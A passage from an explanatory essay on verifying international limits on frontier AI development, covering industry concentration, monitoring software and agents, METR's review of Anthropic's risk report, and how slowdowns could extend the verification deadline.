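The AI industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of nuclear-related equipment under export controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps in making advanced AI chips. International rules could focus on perhaps five to ten developers. He would make access to chips conditional on accepting oversight, so governments would not have to rely on goodwill. Even so, he writes that building the institutions "may take years or decades", and his plans assume that AI progress will keep requiring very large amounts of computing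 power.

Software might help most. Engineers can copy a monitoring program to every data centre in a day, whereas the test-ban network required building stations on remote islands. AI could also speed up verification research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models. Inspectors might hand similar monitoring work to agents, but they would need reasons to trust an AI that inspects AI. But the same tools also speed up AI developers, and tamper-resistant hardware still has to be installed one building at a time.

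### What could lengthen it

Faster AI progress shortens the deadline and also makes the measurement problem harder. If capabilities grow twice as fast, three years bring six years' worth of change at the old pace, and a test validated on one generation of models may fail on the next. Seismologists had an advantage because explosions stayed the same while their instruments improved.

Secrecy is another obstacle. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with private data and judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Access therefore revealed something the published report had not. But METR's own report contained redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder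 Sam McCandlish defended them, saying the details could give other developers a road map, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. An international inspectorate would face a stronger form of this objection, because some of its member governments would be home to the company's rivals.

Governments might also extend the deadline. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its forecasters want one. Suppose the average wait is 20 years with a weak start and 30 without, and that early checks make a slowdown credible enough to extend the deadline from three years to five. Then *q*₁ rises from 14 to 22 percent, while *q*₀ stays at about 10 percent. The gain rises from 4.4 to 12.6 percentage points, well above what either value of *F* requires. Most of the benefit would come from the extra two years, which governments could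 secure only with a check that rivals believed. A count of computing use might qualify, but a signed statement that a company ran its safety tests probably would not, since it doesn't show how fast the company is moving.
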